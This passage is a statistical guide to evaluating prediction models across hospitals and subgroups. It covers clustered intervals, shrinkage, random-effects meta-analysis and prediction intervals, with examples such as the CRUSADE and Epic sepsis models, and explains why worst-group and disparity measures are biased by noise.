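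The AUC and F1 are not simple averages, so this formula does not cover them, but a cluster bootstrap does. The evaluator draws whole sites at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data, then recalculates the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models, includes this method (Chandrahas, 2026). Drawing individual patients instead of sites would ignore the clustering.

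### Few cases or few sites

Miller's method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova object that many evaluations are too small for this. They simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 independent questions, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Ordinary bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely. Wilson intervals did well, as did Bayesian ones, which combine the data with a prior assumption about which accuracies are plausible. When questions came in clusters and data were scarce, clustered standard errors failed too, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave intervals that contained the true accuracy as often as they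 should.

Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than the titles of their papers suggest. They accept the normal approximation when an evaluation has thousands of cases, and Miller recommends that new evaluations have at least 1,000 questions. But splitting results by group turns a large evaluation into many small ones. FrontierMath, one of Bowyer and colleagues' examples, has around 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, and some categories have fewer than three problems.

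Later simulations support the objection. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared methods on 15 to 100 cases and recommends the Wilson interval for a single share of correct answers. Nearly all the bootstrap intervals were overconfident, and Arawjo advises against them below 100 cases. The cluster bootstrap also has too few different combinations to draw from when there are few sites. With three sites there are only ten, however many patients each site has.

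The Wilson interval is a good default for independent cases. For clustered cases, a quick correction is to divide the number of cases by the design effect before applying the Wilson formula. With this correction, an accuracy of 90% on the 5,000 patients from ten sites has an interval of 87% to 92%, instead of 89% to 91%. The corrected interval is still slightly too narrow, because an estimate of ρ from ten sites is uncertain.

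Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian model allows for that uncertainty. It assumes that each cluster's accuracy comes from a beta distribution with mean θ and concentration d. A larger d means that the clusters' accuracies are more similar, and ρ equals 1/(d + 1). The method draws many pairs of θ and d from the prior and weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed number of correct answers in each cluster. The interval for θ is calculated from the weighted draws.

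Hospital evaluators should change the model's prior to allow for much larger values of d before they use it. The published prior has an average d of 1, which corresponds to very strong clustering. For ρ = 0.02, d has to be 49, which this prior almost never produces. With the published prior, the model would therefore overestimate the differences between hospitals and give intervals that are too wide.

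### Borrowing from the other groups

A correct interval for a small group may be too wide to be useful. Shrinkage makes the estimate more precise by pulling the group's score towards what the other groups suggest. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

μ + γ(s − μ), with γ = τ² / (τ² + v)

Here s is the group's own score, μ is the overall mean, τ is the standard deviation of the true scores across groups, and v is the sampling variance of s. The weight γ is close to 1 for a large group, whose estimate stays near its own score, and close to 0 for a tiny one.

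Suppose a group of 25 cases scores 0.60, the overall mean is 0.85 and τ is 0.05. Then v = 0.60 × 0.40 / 25 = 0.0096, so γ = 0.0025 / 0.0121 = 0.21. The estimate is 0.85 − 0.21 × 0.25, or about 0.80. If groups usually differ by about five points, most of a 25-point shortfall in 25 cases is probably due to chance.

The result depends on how v is calculated. A variance estimated from 25 cases is noisy, so *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) pools the variance across groups. With the overall accuracy of 0.85, v is 0.85 × 0.15 / 25 = 0.0051, and the estimate drops to 0.77. In the paper's hospital data, intervals with the pooled variance had close to the right coverage, while intervals with each group's own variance were too narrow.

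If τ really is 0.05, shrinkage reduces the typical error for a group of 25 from about 0.07 to 0.04. It helps much less when the groups' true scores differ a lot, because γ is then close to 1 even for small groups. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's language model phi-4 on 34 types of task from about 27 questions each, and checked the estimates against the results on all 9,324 questions. The typical error of the raw scores was 0.082, and shrinking them towards a common mean barely reduced it.

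Adding information about the tasks helped more. Kawano and colleagues used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, and pooled information across related types of task. This lowered the typical error to 0.059, with interval coverage between 93% and 95%. For patients, the equivalent of this share would be a known predictor of difficulty, such as disease severity or image quality.

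### Structured regression and SureMap

When a group combines several attributes, results for each attribute can help estimate its score. For example, results for all women and for everyone over 80 provide some information about women over 80, even if the test set includes few of them. Herlihy and colleagues' structured regression predicts each group's score from its attributes, with one term for each sex, age band and ethnicity, and one for each full combination. A penalty, whose strength is set by cross-validation, pushes terms towards zero unless the data support them. Without the penalty, the method returns the raw scores, and with a very strong one it gives every group the same score.

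Structured regression was tested on a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, using records of diabetes patients from 130 American hospitals. The model was trained on a quarter of the data. Its scores on the other three quarters, 73,988 admissions, were treated as the true scores, and each test estimated them from a sample of 5,000 of those admissions. Sex, age and ethnicity gave 32 groups. Nearly half had fewer than 25 people, and one, Hispanic women over 80, had six. Structured regression was much more accurate than the raw scores, especially in small groups, and its intervals were up to 20% narrower without losing coverage. Two simpler kinds of shrinkage did about as well on average, but the regression comes with a tested way to calculate intervals and can include other explanatory variables, such as the number of earlier hospital stays.

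It can also test whether a combination of attributes has an effect beyond those of the individual attributes. Herlihy and colleagues analysed the word error rates of five commercial speech-recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, the data supported an extra effect of combining race and gender. When they averaged the error rates for each speaker to account for clustering, they still found effects of race and of gender, but no clear evidence of an extra effect for the combination.

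*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) treats a group's score as the sum of an overall effect, an effect of each attribute and effects of their combinations. It sets the amount of shrinkage for each kind of effect with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates the error of the shrunken scores without knowing the true ones. This avoids splitting scarce data for cross-validation.

The method can also use results from elsewhere. If several hospitals buy the same model, each can share its group scores and group sizes without sharing patient records. Khodak and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts income, trained on Californian census data and evaluated in 50 other states and territories. With a tenth of the data, using results from the other places halved the typical error of the raw scores, although it increased the error in two places. On speech recordings divided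 into 20 collections, it reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 in every collection.

SureMap's gains were less consistent when it used only one dataset. It clearly beat the alternatives on the diabetes records and on another census dataset, but on speech it did about as well as a simpler shrinkage method. Most of its advantage came from the overall and single-attribute effects. The tests left out groups with fewer than 40 cases in the full data because their true scores were too uncertain, so the evidence for the rarest groups is weaker.

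### When shrinkage hides a failing group

Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage biases results towards smaller gaps between groups, and so can make a model look fairer than it is. The problem is serious for a group that is a real exception. Suppose the true accuracy of the group in the earlier example is 0.60, and its raw score is exactly right. With μ = 0.85 and τ = 0.05, the shrunken estimate depends on how many cases the group has:

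| Cases in the group | Weight on its own score | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 400 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 1,600 | 0.94 | 0.61 |

Even with 100 cases, the estimate is 12 points too high. The formula assumes that true scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, which makes a group 25 points below the mean almost impossible. Disaggregated evaluation is partly meant to find such groups. Structured regression can help if the failure affects everyone with one of the attributes, because the failure will then also appear in larger groups. It helps least when the model fails only on one rare combination of attributes.

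Raw scores are also misleading on their own, because the lowest of many noisy scores is usually below that group's true score. The best reply to the objection is to report both the raw and shrunken scores, with their intervals and the number of cases. In the example, the raw score is 0.60, with a Wilson interval of 0.41 to 0.77. The shrunken estimate with the pooled variance is 0.77, with an interval of about 0.69 to 0.85. The raw interval lies entirely below the overall mean of 0.85, while the shrunken one just reaches it. A reader who saw only the shrunken score might dismiss the group as slightly below average. A reader who saw both would sensibly conclude that the group may be failing and that the evaluator should test more of its members before anyone relies on the model for them.

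### Dropping, merging or collecting more

Evaluators often drop very small groups or merge them into a category such as "other". Herlihy and colleagues point out that both practices can leave harm to these groups undetected. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases, which is reasonable for a tool that guarantees its results. A table can still include a smaller group if it shows the interval. If the model is right about five of six people, the Wilson interval is 0.44 to 0.97, which is wide enough that readers are unlikely to think the result is precise.

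A shrunken estimate for a group of six people needs a clear label. With the pooled variance and τ = 0.05, about 90% of the weight is on the overall mean, so the estimate is mostly a prediction from other people's results. It may be the best available guess, but it isn't evidence that anyone tested the model on this group.

Collecting more cases is the only option that adds information about the group itself. A test set doesn't have to match the population, so the evaluator can include more people from small groups and correct the overall average with weights. Within each group, however, selection should be random. Kawano and colleagues simulated biased selection using conversations that people had rated for satisfaction, making responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to enter the sample. Larger samples did not remove the bias. The 95% intervals narrowed around the wrong value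 and contained the true value well under 95% of the time.

### How many cases each group needs

A share p, such as accuracy, needs about 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e² independent cases for a margin of ±e. The table uses this formula and the earlier approximation for the AUC. The last row uses a version of Miller's sample-size formula for comparing two separate sets of cases.

| Aim | Independent cases needed |
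|---|---|
| Accuracy near 0.90, within ±0.05 | 139 in the group |
| Sensitivity near 0.90, within ±0.05 | 139 ill people, or about 2,800 people if 5% are ill |
| AUC near 0.80, within ±0.05 | 112 ill people, or about 2,240 people if 5% are ill |
| 80% chance of detecting a gap between 90% and 85% accuracy | 683 in each group |

Detecting a gap between two groups takes many more cases than measuring one group's score, because both scores are uncertain. Comparing two models on the same questions takes fewer, because some of the noise cancels. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference between two models takes 969 questions.

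If the cases are clustered, the evaluator should multiply these numbers by the design effect. With 20 group members per site and ρ = 0.02, the design effect is 1.38, so 139 cases become 192, which would come from about ten sites.

Medical researchers often use a simpler rule, which is to include at least 100 people who have the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) recommend this in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, after testing six published models on samples of different sizes drawn from a large dataset. If the AUC is 0.80 and 5% of people have the outcome, 100 people with the outcome give a margin of error of about ±0.05, and 200 give about ±0.04. The rule is meant for a whole study, so an evaluator who wants equally precise results for each group has to meet it in every group.

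Estimating calibration precisely can require even more people. *External validation of clinical prediction models* reports that even 200 people with the outcome and 200 without it can give imprecise results. It proposes simulating the study beforehand instead. The researcher specifies the range of risks the model is likely to predict and how well calibrated it is, then generates artificial datasets of increasing size until the intervals are narrow enough. For a report by group, the researcher should repeat the simulation with each group's expected risks, since a group with few high-risk members will need more people than one with many.

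## Reporting how much performance varies between sites

The standard deviation of a model's observed site scores usually overstates how much its true performance varies between sites, because part of the scatter is sampling noise. At a site with 25 ill and 475 healthy patients, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.054. If a model had a true AUC of 0.80 at each of ten such sites, the observed AUCs would still have a standard deviation of about 0.05.

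For sites of similar size, the true variation and the noise add up:

Variance of observed scores ≈ τ² + average sampling variance

Here τ is the between-site standard deviation of the true score. If the observed AUCs at these hospitals had a standard deviation of 0.07, τ would be √(0.07² − 0.054²), or about 0.045.

### The random-effects model

When sites differ in size, evaluators can estimate τ with a random-effects model, the standard tool for combining studies in a meta-analysis. The model has two levels:

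yᵢ ~ N(μᵢ, sᵢ²) and μᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²)

The observed score yᵢ at site i varies around that site's true score μᵢ with standard error sᵢ. The true scores vary around an overall mean μ with standard deviation τ. A fixed-effect analysis, by contrast, assumes that τ is zero. The scores can come from held-out sites or from separate studies of one finished model. The evaluator then:

1. Calculates a score and its standard error at each site.
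2. Converts them to a scale on which the true scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Estimates τ, usually by restricted maximum likelihood (REML).
4. Gives each site the weight wᵢ = 1/(sᵢ² + τ²) and calculates the mean, μ̂ = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ.
5. Calculates the intervals and converts everything back to the original scale.

The weights depend heavily on τ. If τ were zero, a site with a standard error of 0.01 would count 25 times as much as one with a standard error of 0.05. With τ = 0.05, it counts only about twice as much. The more the sites truly differ, the closer the result comes to the macro-average.

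The usual scale for the AUC in step 2 is the logit, log(AUC / (1 − AUC)). Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, simulated 1,000 studies of 500,000 patients each, so sampling noise was negligible. The true AUCs were often skewed, especially when the predictors' effects differed a lot between studies, and the logit scale removed most of the skew. If a study gives only an AUC with a 95% interval from L to U, the standard error on the logit scale is (logit U − logit L) / 3.92.

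The simplest standard error for the mean is 1/√Σwᵢ, but it treats τ as known. The Hartung-Knapp correction multiplies this standard error by q, where q² = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − μ̂)² / (k − 1) and k is the number of sites. It also replaces 1.96 with the larger value from a t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With few sites, q can fall well below 1 by chance and make the interval too narrow. *Machine Learning for Clinical Outcome Prediction After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement* (Alizadehasl, Abdi Bastami and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a modified version in which q is never less than 1.

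### The average site and the next site

Two different intervals come out of the same analysis, and a reader who takes one for the other can be badly misled.

| Interval | What it covers | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | The average true score over sites like these | μ̂ ± t(k − 1) × SE |
| Prediction interval | The true score at one new site like these | μ̂ ± t(k − 2) × √(τ² + SE²) |

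SE is the standard error of the mean. Testing at more sites shrinks it towards zero, and the confidence interval narrows with it. The formula for the prediction interval also includes τ, so that interval can never be much narrower than μ̂ ± 1.96τ. A hospital considering whether to adopt a model needs the prediction interval.

The two can be far apart, as they are for CRUSADE, a score that predicts major bleeding in patients admitted with a common type of heart attack. Its first external validation, *Evaluating the Performance of the Can Rapid Risk Stratification of Unstable Angina* (2010), covered 782 patients at one Spanish centre. The AUC was 0.82, and the researchers concluded that the score was "generally validated". *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the 95% confidence interval as 0.77 to 0.87.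 A hospital might have inferred from this interval that it could count on an AUC of at least 0.77.

Other researchers then tested CRUSADE eight more times. Over all nine validations, the average AUC was 0.69, with a confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.76, which lies entirely below the first one. The estimate of τ was 0.09. These figures are enough to reconstruct the prediction interval:

1. The confidence interval is about 0.13 wide, so the standard error of the mean is 0.13 / 3.92 = 0.033.
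2. The standard deviation for a new site is √(0.09² + 0.033²) = 0.096.
3. With a multiplier of 1.96, the interval is 0.69 ± 0.19, or 0.50 to 0.88. The published interval is 0.5 to 0.89, and the difference is due to rounding.
4. With the t-distribution for nine sites, the multiplier is 2.36 and the interval is 0.46 to 0.92.

CRUSADE could therefore be anywhere from useless to very good at a new hospital. More studies would hardly narrow this range, because τ² accounts for 88% of the variance in step 2.

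### How much variation to expect

CRUSADE is one of 469 models that van Leeuwen and colleagues took from a registry of cardiovascular prediction models, with 1,603 external validations in total. Half of the models (239) had only one validation and just 69 had five or more, so most had too few to estimate τ separately. The researchers instead estimated the distribution of τ across all the models and found a mean of 0.055 and a standard deviation of 0.015. *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, a lay summary of the study in Statistics Views, estimates that if a model's average AUC is 0.7, its AUC will range from about 0.6 to 0.8 between settings.

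They then used each model's first few validations to predict the result of the next one. With one validation, the standard methods set τ to zero, and their 95% intervals contained the next result far too rarely. Random-effects intervals contained it close to 95% of the time only once a model had five validations. Setting τ to 0.055 worked well with any number of validations, as did a Bayesian analysis that used the estimated distribution of τ as its prior.

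The method would have helped readers of the first CRUSADE study. The Spanish centre may differ from the average site, and so may the next hospital, so τ² enters twice:

0.82 ± 1.96 × √(0.026² + 0.055² + 0.055²) = 0.66 to 0.98

Unlike the original interval, this one contains the later average of 0.69. The models' average AUCs had a mean of 0.73 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so an AUC of 0.82 is probably a little high by chance. Also allowing for this moves the interval to roughly 0.64 to 0.92.

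The value of 0.055 may not apply to other kinds of model, because it comes from cardiovascular models that researchers validated in separate publications, often with different definitions of the predictors and outcomes. In *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance* (Snell, Hua and colleagues, 2016), two models had a τ of only about 0.02. Snell's team had the individual patients' records and could analyse every study in the same way. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) found moderate variation across British general practices for QRISK2, the cardiovascular risk model. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives a model of covid-19 deaths as an example of large variation.

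| What the model predicts | Tested in | Average AUC | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep vein thrombosis | 12 studies | 0.69 | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Death from breast cancer | 8 countries | 0.71 | 0.66 to 0.76 |
| Cardiovascular disease (QRISK2) | 364 practices | 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.88 |
| Death from covid-19 | 24 cohorts | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Major bleeding (CRUSADE) | 9 studies | 0.69 | 0.50 to 0.89 |

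The first and last models have the same average AUC, but a hospital would know much more about what to expect from the first.

Each of the five rows reports how one model, or one way of building a model, performed in different places. Many meta-analyses pool different models instead. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies of various sepsis models and found an average AUC of 0.913, with a confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933 and a prediction interval of 0.660 to 0.983. For deaths after heart valve replacement, Alizadehasl and colleagues found an average of 0.791 and a prediction interval of 0.480 to 0.940. Such intervals reflect differences between models as well as between hospitals, so they are a poor guide to how much a single model's performance varies from one hospital to another.

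### Why I² is a poor measure of variation

Most meta-analyses also report I², the percentage of the variation in observed scores that comes from true differences between sites. For sites of similar size, it is roughly τ² / (τ² + s²), where s is the standard error at one site. Because s is in the formula, I² depends on how many patients each site tested. Suppose τ is 0.05:

| Standard error at each site | I² |
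|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 96% |

The model's true performance varies by the same amount in all three rows. An I² of 96% may therefore mean only that the sites were large, and an I² of 20% may mean that the sites were too small to reveal serious differences.

In the published examples, I² was 81% for QRISK2 and 43% for the breast cancer model, but the prediction intervals were about equally wide, at 0.12 and 0.10. Riley and colleagues recommend the prediction interval as the better measure. Evaluators can still report I² if they give τ and the prediction interval alongside it.

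### The Epic sepsis model at four health systems

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective test, across several American health systems, of the updated Epic Sepsis Model that Tuttle and colleagues tested in the Boston area. The study followed 227,091 hospital encounters (emergency visits and admissions) and defined sepsis by the same clinical criteria everywhere. Each health system had first fine-tuned the model on its own past patients. The researchers found the threshold for each system at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases before onset.

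| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

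Every AUC has a 95% interval within about ±0.01, so chance explains almost none of these differences. Staff at Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of their own, a much narrower range.

How the sites rank depends on the measure. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If sepsis were as common there as in Oregon, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about half of MetroHealth's alarms would be correct instead of a fifth.

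The thresholds matter most to whoever sets up the model. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a score of 20 would set off an alarm in Michigan but at none of the other three sites. If all four used Emory's threshold of 37, sensitivity would stay at 60% at Emory and drop only slightly at MetroHealth, but Michigan would miss many more cases. The number missed depends on how Michigan's scores are distributed. If the share of its sepsis patients above a given score fell exponentially as the score rose, which is only a rough guess, Michigan would catch about 26% of them instead of 60%. If all four used Michigan's threshold of 14, the other three would catch more than 60% of cases but raise more false alarms.

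These gaps remained after each health system fine-tuned the model, so local tuning does not make scores mean the same thing at every site. Local thresholds don't make the workload equal either. At 60% sensitivity, staff in Michigan would deal with nearly seven false alarms for each correct one, compared with about three in Oregon.

The researchers also followed Epic's advice to exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. This removed 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan and 10% at Emory. If those patients were counted as missed, sensitivity would be 42% in Michigan and 54% at Emory.

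The new version outperformed the old one at all four health systems, where the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The evidence that hospitals should prefer the new version is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any single estimate of how well it will work. Wong and colleagues advise each institution to run its own validation.

A random-effects analysis of the four AUCs shows that four sites give little information about the AUC at a fifth. The AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.046, nearly all of it true variation between sites. With equal weights on the logit scale, the average is 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.79 to 0.93. The prediction interval for a new site is much wider, from 0.49 to 0.98, because with four sites the t-distribution has only two degrees of freedom and the multiplier is 4.3. Without the logit scale, the upper end of the prediction interval would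 be 1.09, above the maximum possible AUC of 1.

An interval that wide accurately reflects the uncertainty in the data but is of little use to a hospital. If sepsis models vary about as much as the cardiovascular models, we can use the cardiovascular τ of 0.055, which gives an interval of 0.75 to 0.99. Tuttle and colleagues' AUC of 0.86 per stay falls well inside both intervals.

### What a forest plot adds

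A forest plot gives each site one row, with a mark for its score and a horizontal line for its confidence interval. The average and the prediction interval go at the bottom. For the Epic model, the plot would show four short lines that don't overlap, so a reader could see immediately that the differences are real.

The plot also shows how the sites are spread, which τ cannot, since the same τ could come from an even spread, two separate clusters of sites, or one site far from the rest. In the breast cancer data, Snell and colleagues noticed that calibration was much worse in one of the eight countries. Leaving that country out of the whole process lowered τ for the calibration slope from 0.22 to 0.16. The prediction interval assumes that performance across sites follows a bell curve, so a single outlier can make the interval too wide for ordinary sites and still fail to describe the unusual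 one.

With hundreds of sites, a forest plot becomes unreadable. For the 364 general practices, Riley and colleagues plotted each practice's AUC against its number of cardiovascular events. The points form a funnel because the AUCs of small practices vary more. They also drew a band that should contain 95% of practices, given the precision of each practice's estimate. About 18 of the 364 should fall outside the band by chance, so falling below it is a reason to investigate a practice but doesn't prove there is a problem.

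### Calibration across sites

Van Calster and colleagues point out that calibration usually varies more between places than the AUC does. The E/O ratio is a simple measure of calibration. It is the number of cases expected under the model divided by the number observed, so it equals 1 when the two numbers match. Evaluators pool it on the log scale.

In the 12 studies of suspected deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg), the average E/O ratio was 1.02, close to the ideal of 1, because overestimates in some studies offset underestimates in others. Riley and colleagues report a prediction interval of 0.38 to 2.72, so in a new population the model might predict anywhere from 38 to 272 cases for every 100 that occur.

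Snell and colleagues analysed almost the same patients with a model that uses sex, recent surgery and swelling of the calf. On the log scale, the mean was 0.022, its standard error 0.116 and τ 0.391. For 12 studies the multiplier is 2.23, so the interval is:

0.022 ± 2.23 × √(0.391² + 0.116²) = −0.89 to 0.93

Converted back, this is an E/O ratio of 0.41 to 2.54.

They then re-estimated the model's intercept, which sets the overall level of risk, in each study where they tested it. After this, the model would predict only about 5% to 14% too many cases in a new population. The AUC hardly changed, as expected, and the calibration slope did not improve. The slope's prediction interval was still 0.60 to 1.35, so the model's predictions could be too extreme in one place and not extreme enough in another.

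A report can combine average performance and variation into one figure, the probability that a model will be good enough at a new site. Snell and colleagues defined good enough as an AUC of at least 0.70 and a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1. With local adjustment, the thrombosis model had a 3% chance of meeting both criteria. For the breast cancer model, adjusting the baseline death rate in each country raised the chance from 22% to 67%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers made each adjustment on the same patients they used to test it.

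Across the 24 cohorts, 65 people died for every 100 deaths the covid-19 model predicted, with a prediction interval of 23 to 189. The model's average calibration slope was 0.50, so its predictions were also far too extreme, which a new intercept alone would not correct.

One reason for such differences is that the disease is more common in some places. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of several ovarian-tumour models at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of the patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. Depending on the model, the AUC was between 0.90 and 0.95 at the cancer centres and between 0.85 and 0.93 elsewhere. In this case, a separate result for each type of centre is more useful than one wide interval, because hospital staff know which type theirs is.

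### Few sites, and not a random sample

With few sites, the estimate of τ is often zero even when performance truly varies. Suppose τ is 0.05 and three sites each have a standard error of 0.05. In about 39% of such studies, the observed AUCs will vary no more than expected from sampling noise alone, and the estimate of τ will be zero. The prediction interval will then be little wider than the confidence interval. An evaluator who gets this result shouldn't report that the model performs equally well everywhere. It is safer to repeat the calculation with a value of τ from similar models and report both intervals.

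Even a precise estimate of τ applies only to sites like the ones tested, and researchers rarely choose those at random. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 731 hospitals use the new model. The study covered nine of them, at four health systems with the staff and data to run it. A small rural hospital may well differ more from these nine than they do from each other. Different published studies can also include the same patients. Nine of the 34 sepsis studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed used the same public database, so the average comes from fewer separate hospitals than it appears to.

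When a dataset contains hundreds of sites, Riley and colleagues suggest setting aside at least 20 for testing, chosen in advance to cover a wide range of populations. This makes the evaluator more likely to find sites where the model fails. But if unusual sites are over-represented, τ will overstate how much performance varies between ordinary sites, so the evaluator should explain how they chose the sites.

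### No model is validated once and for all

Van Calster and colleagues go further and argue that nobody should call a prediction model "validated", because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. A good result from one hospital describes the model's performance at that hospital in that period. They also object to journals requiring an external validation in every paper about a new model, since this may encourage researchers to pick a setting where the model does well.

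Changes over time can harm a model's performance as much as a move to another hospital. EuroSCORE predicts deaths after heart surgery, and researchers checked it against 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average predicted risk was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average predicted risk was 7.6%, so the predicted risk had grown from about 1.4 times the actual death rate to 2.7 times. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so anyone who monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem.

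One objection to this standard is that no amount of evidence could meet it. Van Calster and colleagues accept that good, consistent results from dozens of recent and varied settings would be reassuring, though they would not guarantee good performance at the next hospital. In practice, the disagreement is mostly about whether to call a model "validated". A narrow prediction interval from many sites can justify trying a model at a new hospital, as long as that hospital first checks it on its own patients and keeps monitoring its calibration.

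Few models have that much evidence, partly because researchers prefer building new models to testing existing ones. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026) reviewed more than a thousand studies, and only two were devoted solely to testing an existing model.

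## Reporting the worst group without being misled by noise

The between-site standard deviation describes how much a model's performance varies, but a reader may also want to know how badly the model does for the people it serves worst. The usual measure of this is the worst-group score, which is the minimum score across groups.

The worst-group score is worth reporting because average accuracy can rise while a model gets worse for one group. Suppose a model is 85% accurate for five groups and 70% accurate for a sixth, all of the same size. After an update, it is 90% accurate for the five and 60% for the sixth. Average accuracy has risen from 82.5% to 85%, so a developer who looked only at the average would release the update, even though the worst-group score has fallen by ten percentage points. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2021), in *Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations*,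 connect judging models by their worst group to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society arranges inequalities to benefit its worst-off members. They also point to research on feedback loops, in which users whom a system serves badly stop using it.

One objection to the worst-group score is that it ignores the other groups. A model that is 71% accurate for all six groups has a better worst-group score than one that is 70% accurate for one group and 95% accurate for the other five. Few people would choose the first model, since five groups lose 24 points each so that one can gain a point. Reporting the average beside the minimum deals with this objection.

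The score also depends on how the evaluator defines the groups, because merging a failing group into a larger one can hide the failure. Specifying the groups in advance helps. The remaining objection is that the minimum is noisy, which is harder to address because the noise also biases the minimum in one direction.

### How noise lowers the minimum

Suppose a model is exactly 80% accurate for each of six groups, and an evaluator tests 100 people from each. The lowest score will still usually be well below 0.80:

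1. Each group's score has a standard error of √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04.
2. The lowest of six independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.267 standard deviations below the mean.
3. The expected lowest score is therefore 0.80 − 1.267 × 0.04, or about 0.75.
4. By symmetry, the expected highest score is about 0.85, so the expected gap is about 10 points.

A table of these six groups would typically show one group at 75% and another at 85%, although the model treats them all alike. Dividing the same 600 people into more groups makes the problem worse, because each group is smaller and there are more chances of an extreme result:

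| Groups | People in each | Expected lowest score | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 0.79 | 3 points |
| 3 | 200 | 0.78 | 5 points |
| 6 | 100 | 0.75 | 10 points |
| 10 | 60 | 0.72 | 16 points |

The lowest observed score is a downward-biased estimate of the worst group's true score, even when the groups really differ. It can never be higher than the observed score of the truly worst group, which is right on average, so its average is at or below the true minimum. The bias is largest when several groups are nearly tied. It almost vanishes when one group is far behind the rest, because that group then comes last nearly every time.

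Small groups are also more likely to come last by chance. If five groups have 1,000 people each and a sixth group has 50, and the model is 80% accurate for all of them, the group of 50 will have the lowest score about 40% of the time, compared with about 17% if all six groups were the same size.

An evaluator can simulate how low the worst group's score would fall by chance. The simulation draws each group's number of correct answers as if the overall accuracy applied to everyone, records the lowest score, and repeats this a few thousand times. For the six groups of 100, a lowest score of 0.75 would be ordinary, but 0.70 or less would occur in only about 7% of tests. An ordinary score doesn't show that the model works equally well for everyone, because a test this small could easily miss a real difference of a few points.

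### Why measures of disparity are too high

Developers comparing many groups often summarize the differences in one figure, such as the gap between the highest and lowest scores, their ratio, or the variance of the scores. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six such measures and found that all tend to overstate the true differences. They proved this for the variance, the mean absolute deviation and the largest deviation from the average, and showed it by simulation for the gap, the ratio and an index borrowed from research on economic inequality. The argument about the minimum also gives a short proof for the gap, because the lowest score is too low on average and the highest is too high, which makes the difference between them too large on average.

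The bias can mislead a developer who compares attributes. Lum and colleagues give the example of a text classifier evaluated on 15 age groups and 40 languages. If people are spread evenly over the groups, the model's performance will seem to vary more across languages than across ages, even when the true variation is the same. A developer might then retrain the model to reduce a disparity that doesn't exist, and so lower its accuracy for every group.

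The variance has the advantage that its bias is known exactly. The bias equals the average sampling variance, so an evaluator can subtract that, as when estimating the variation between sites:

Corrected variance = observed variance − (1/K) × Σ sₖ(1 − sₖ)/nₖ

Here K is the number of groups, and sₖ and nₖ are the accuracy and size of group k. If the result is negative, the evaluator reports zero. Statisticians have used this correction since the 1950s.

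Suppose six groups of 100 score 0.74, 0.77, 0.79, 0.81, 0.83 and 0.86, a gap of 12 points between the best and the worst. The observed variance is 0.00184 and the average sampling variance is 0.00158, which leaves 0.00026 as the estimated variance of the true scores. That is a standard deviation of 1.6 points, compared with 4.3 points for the observed scores.

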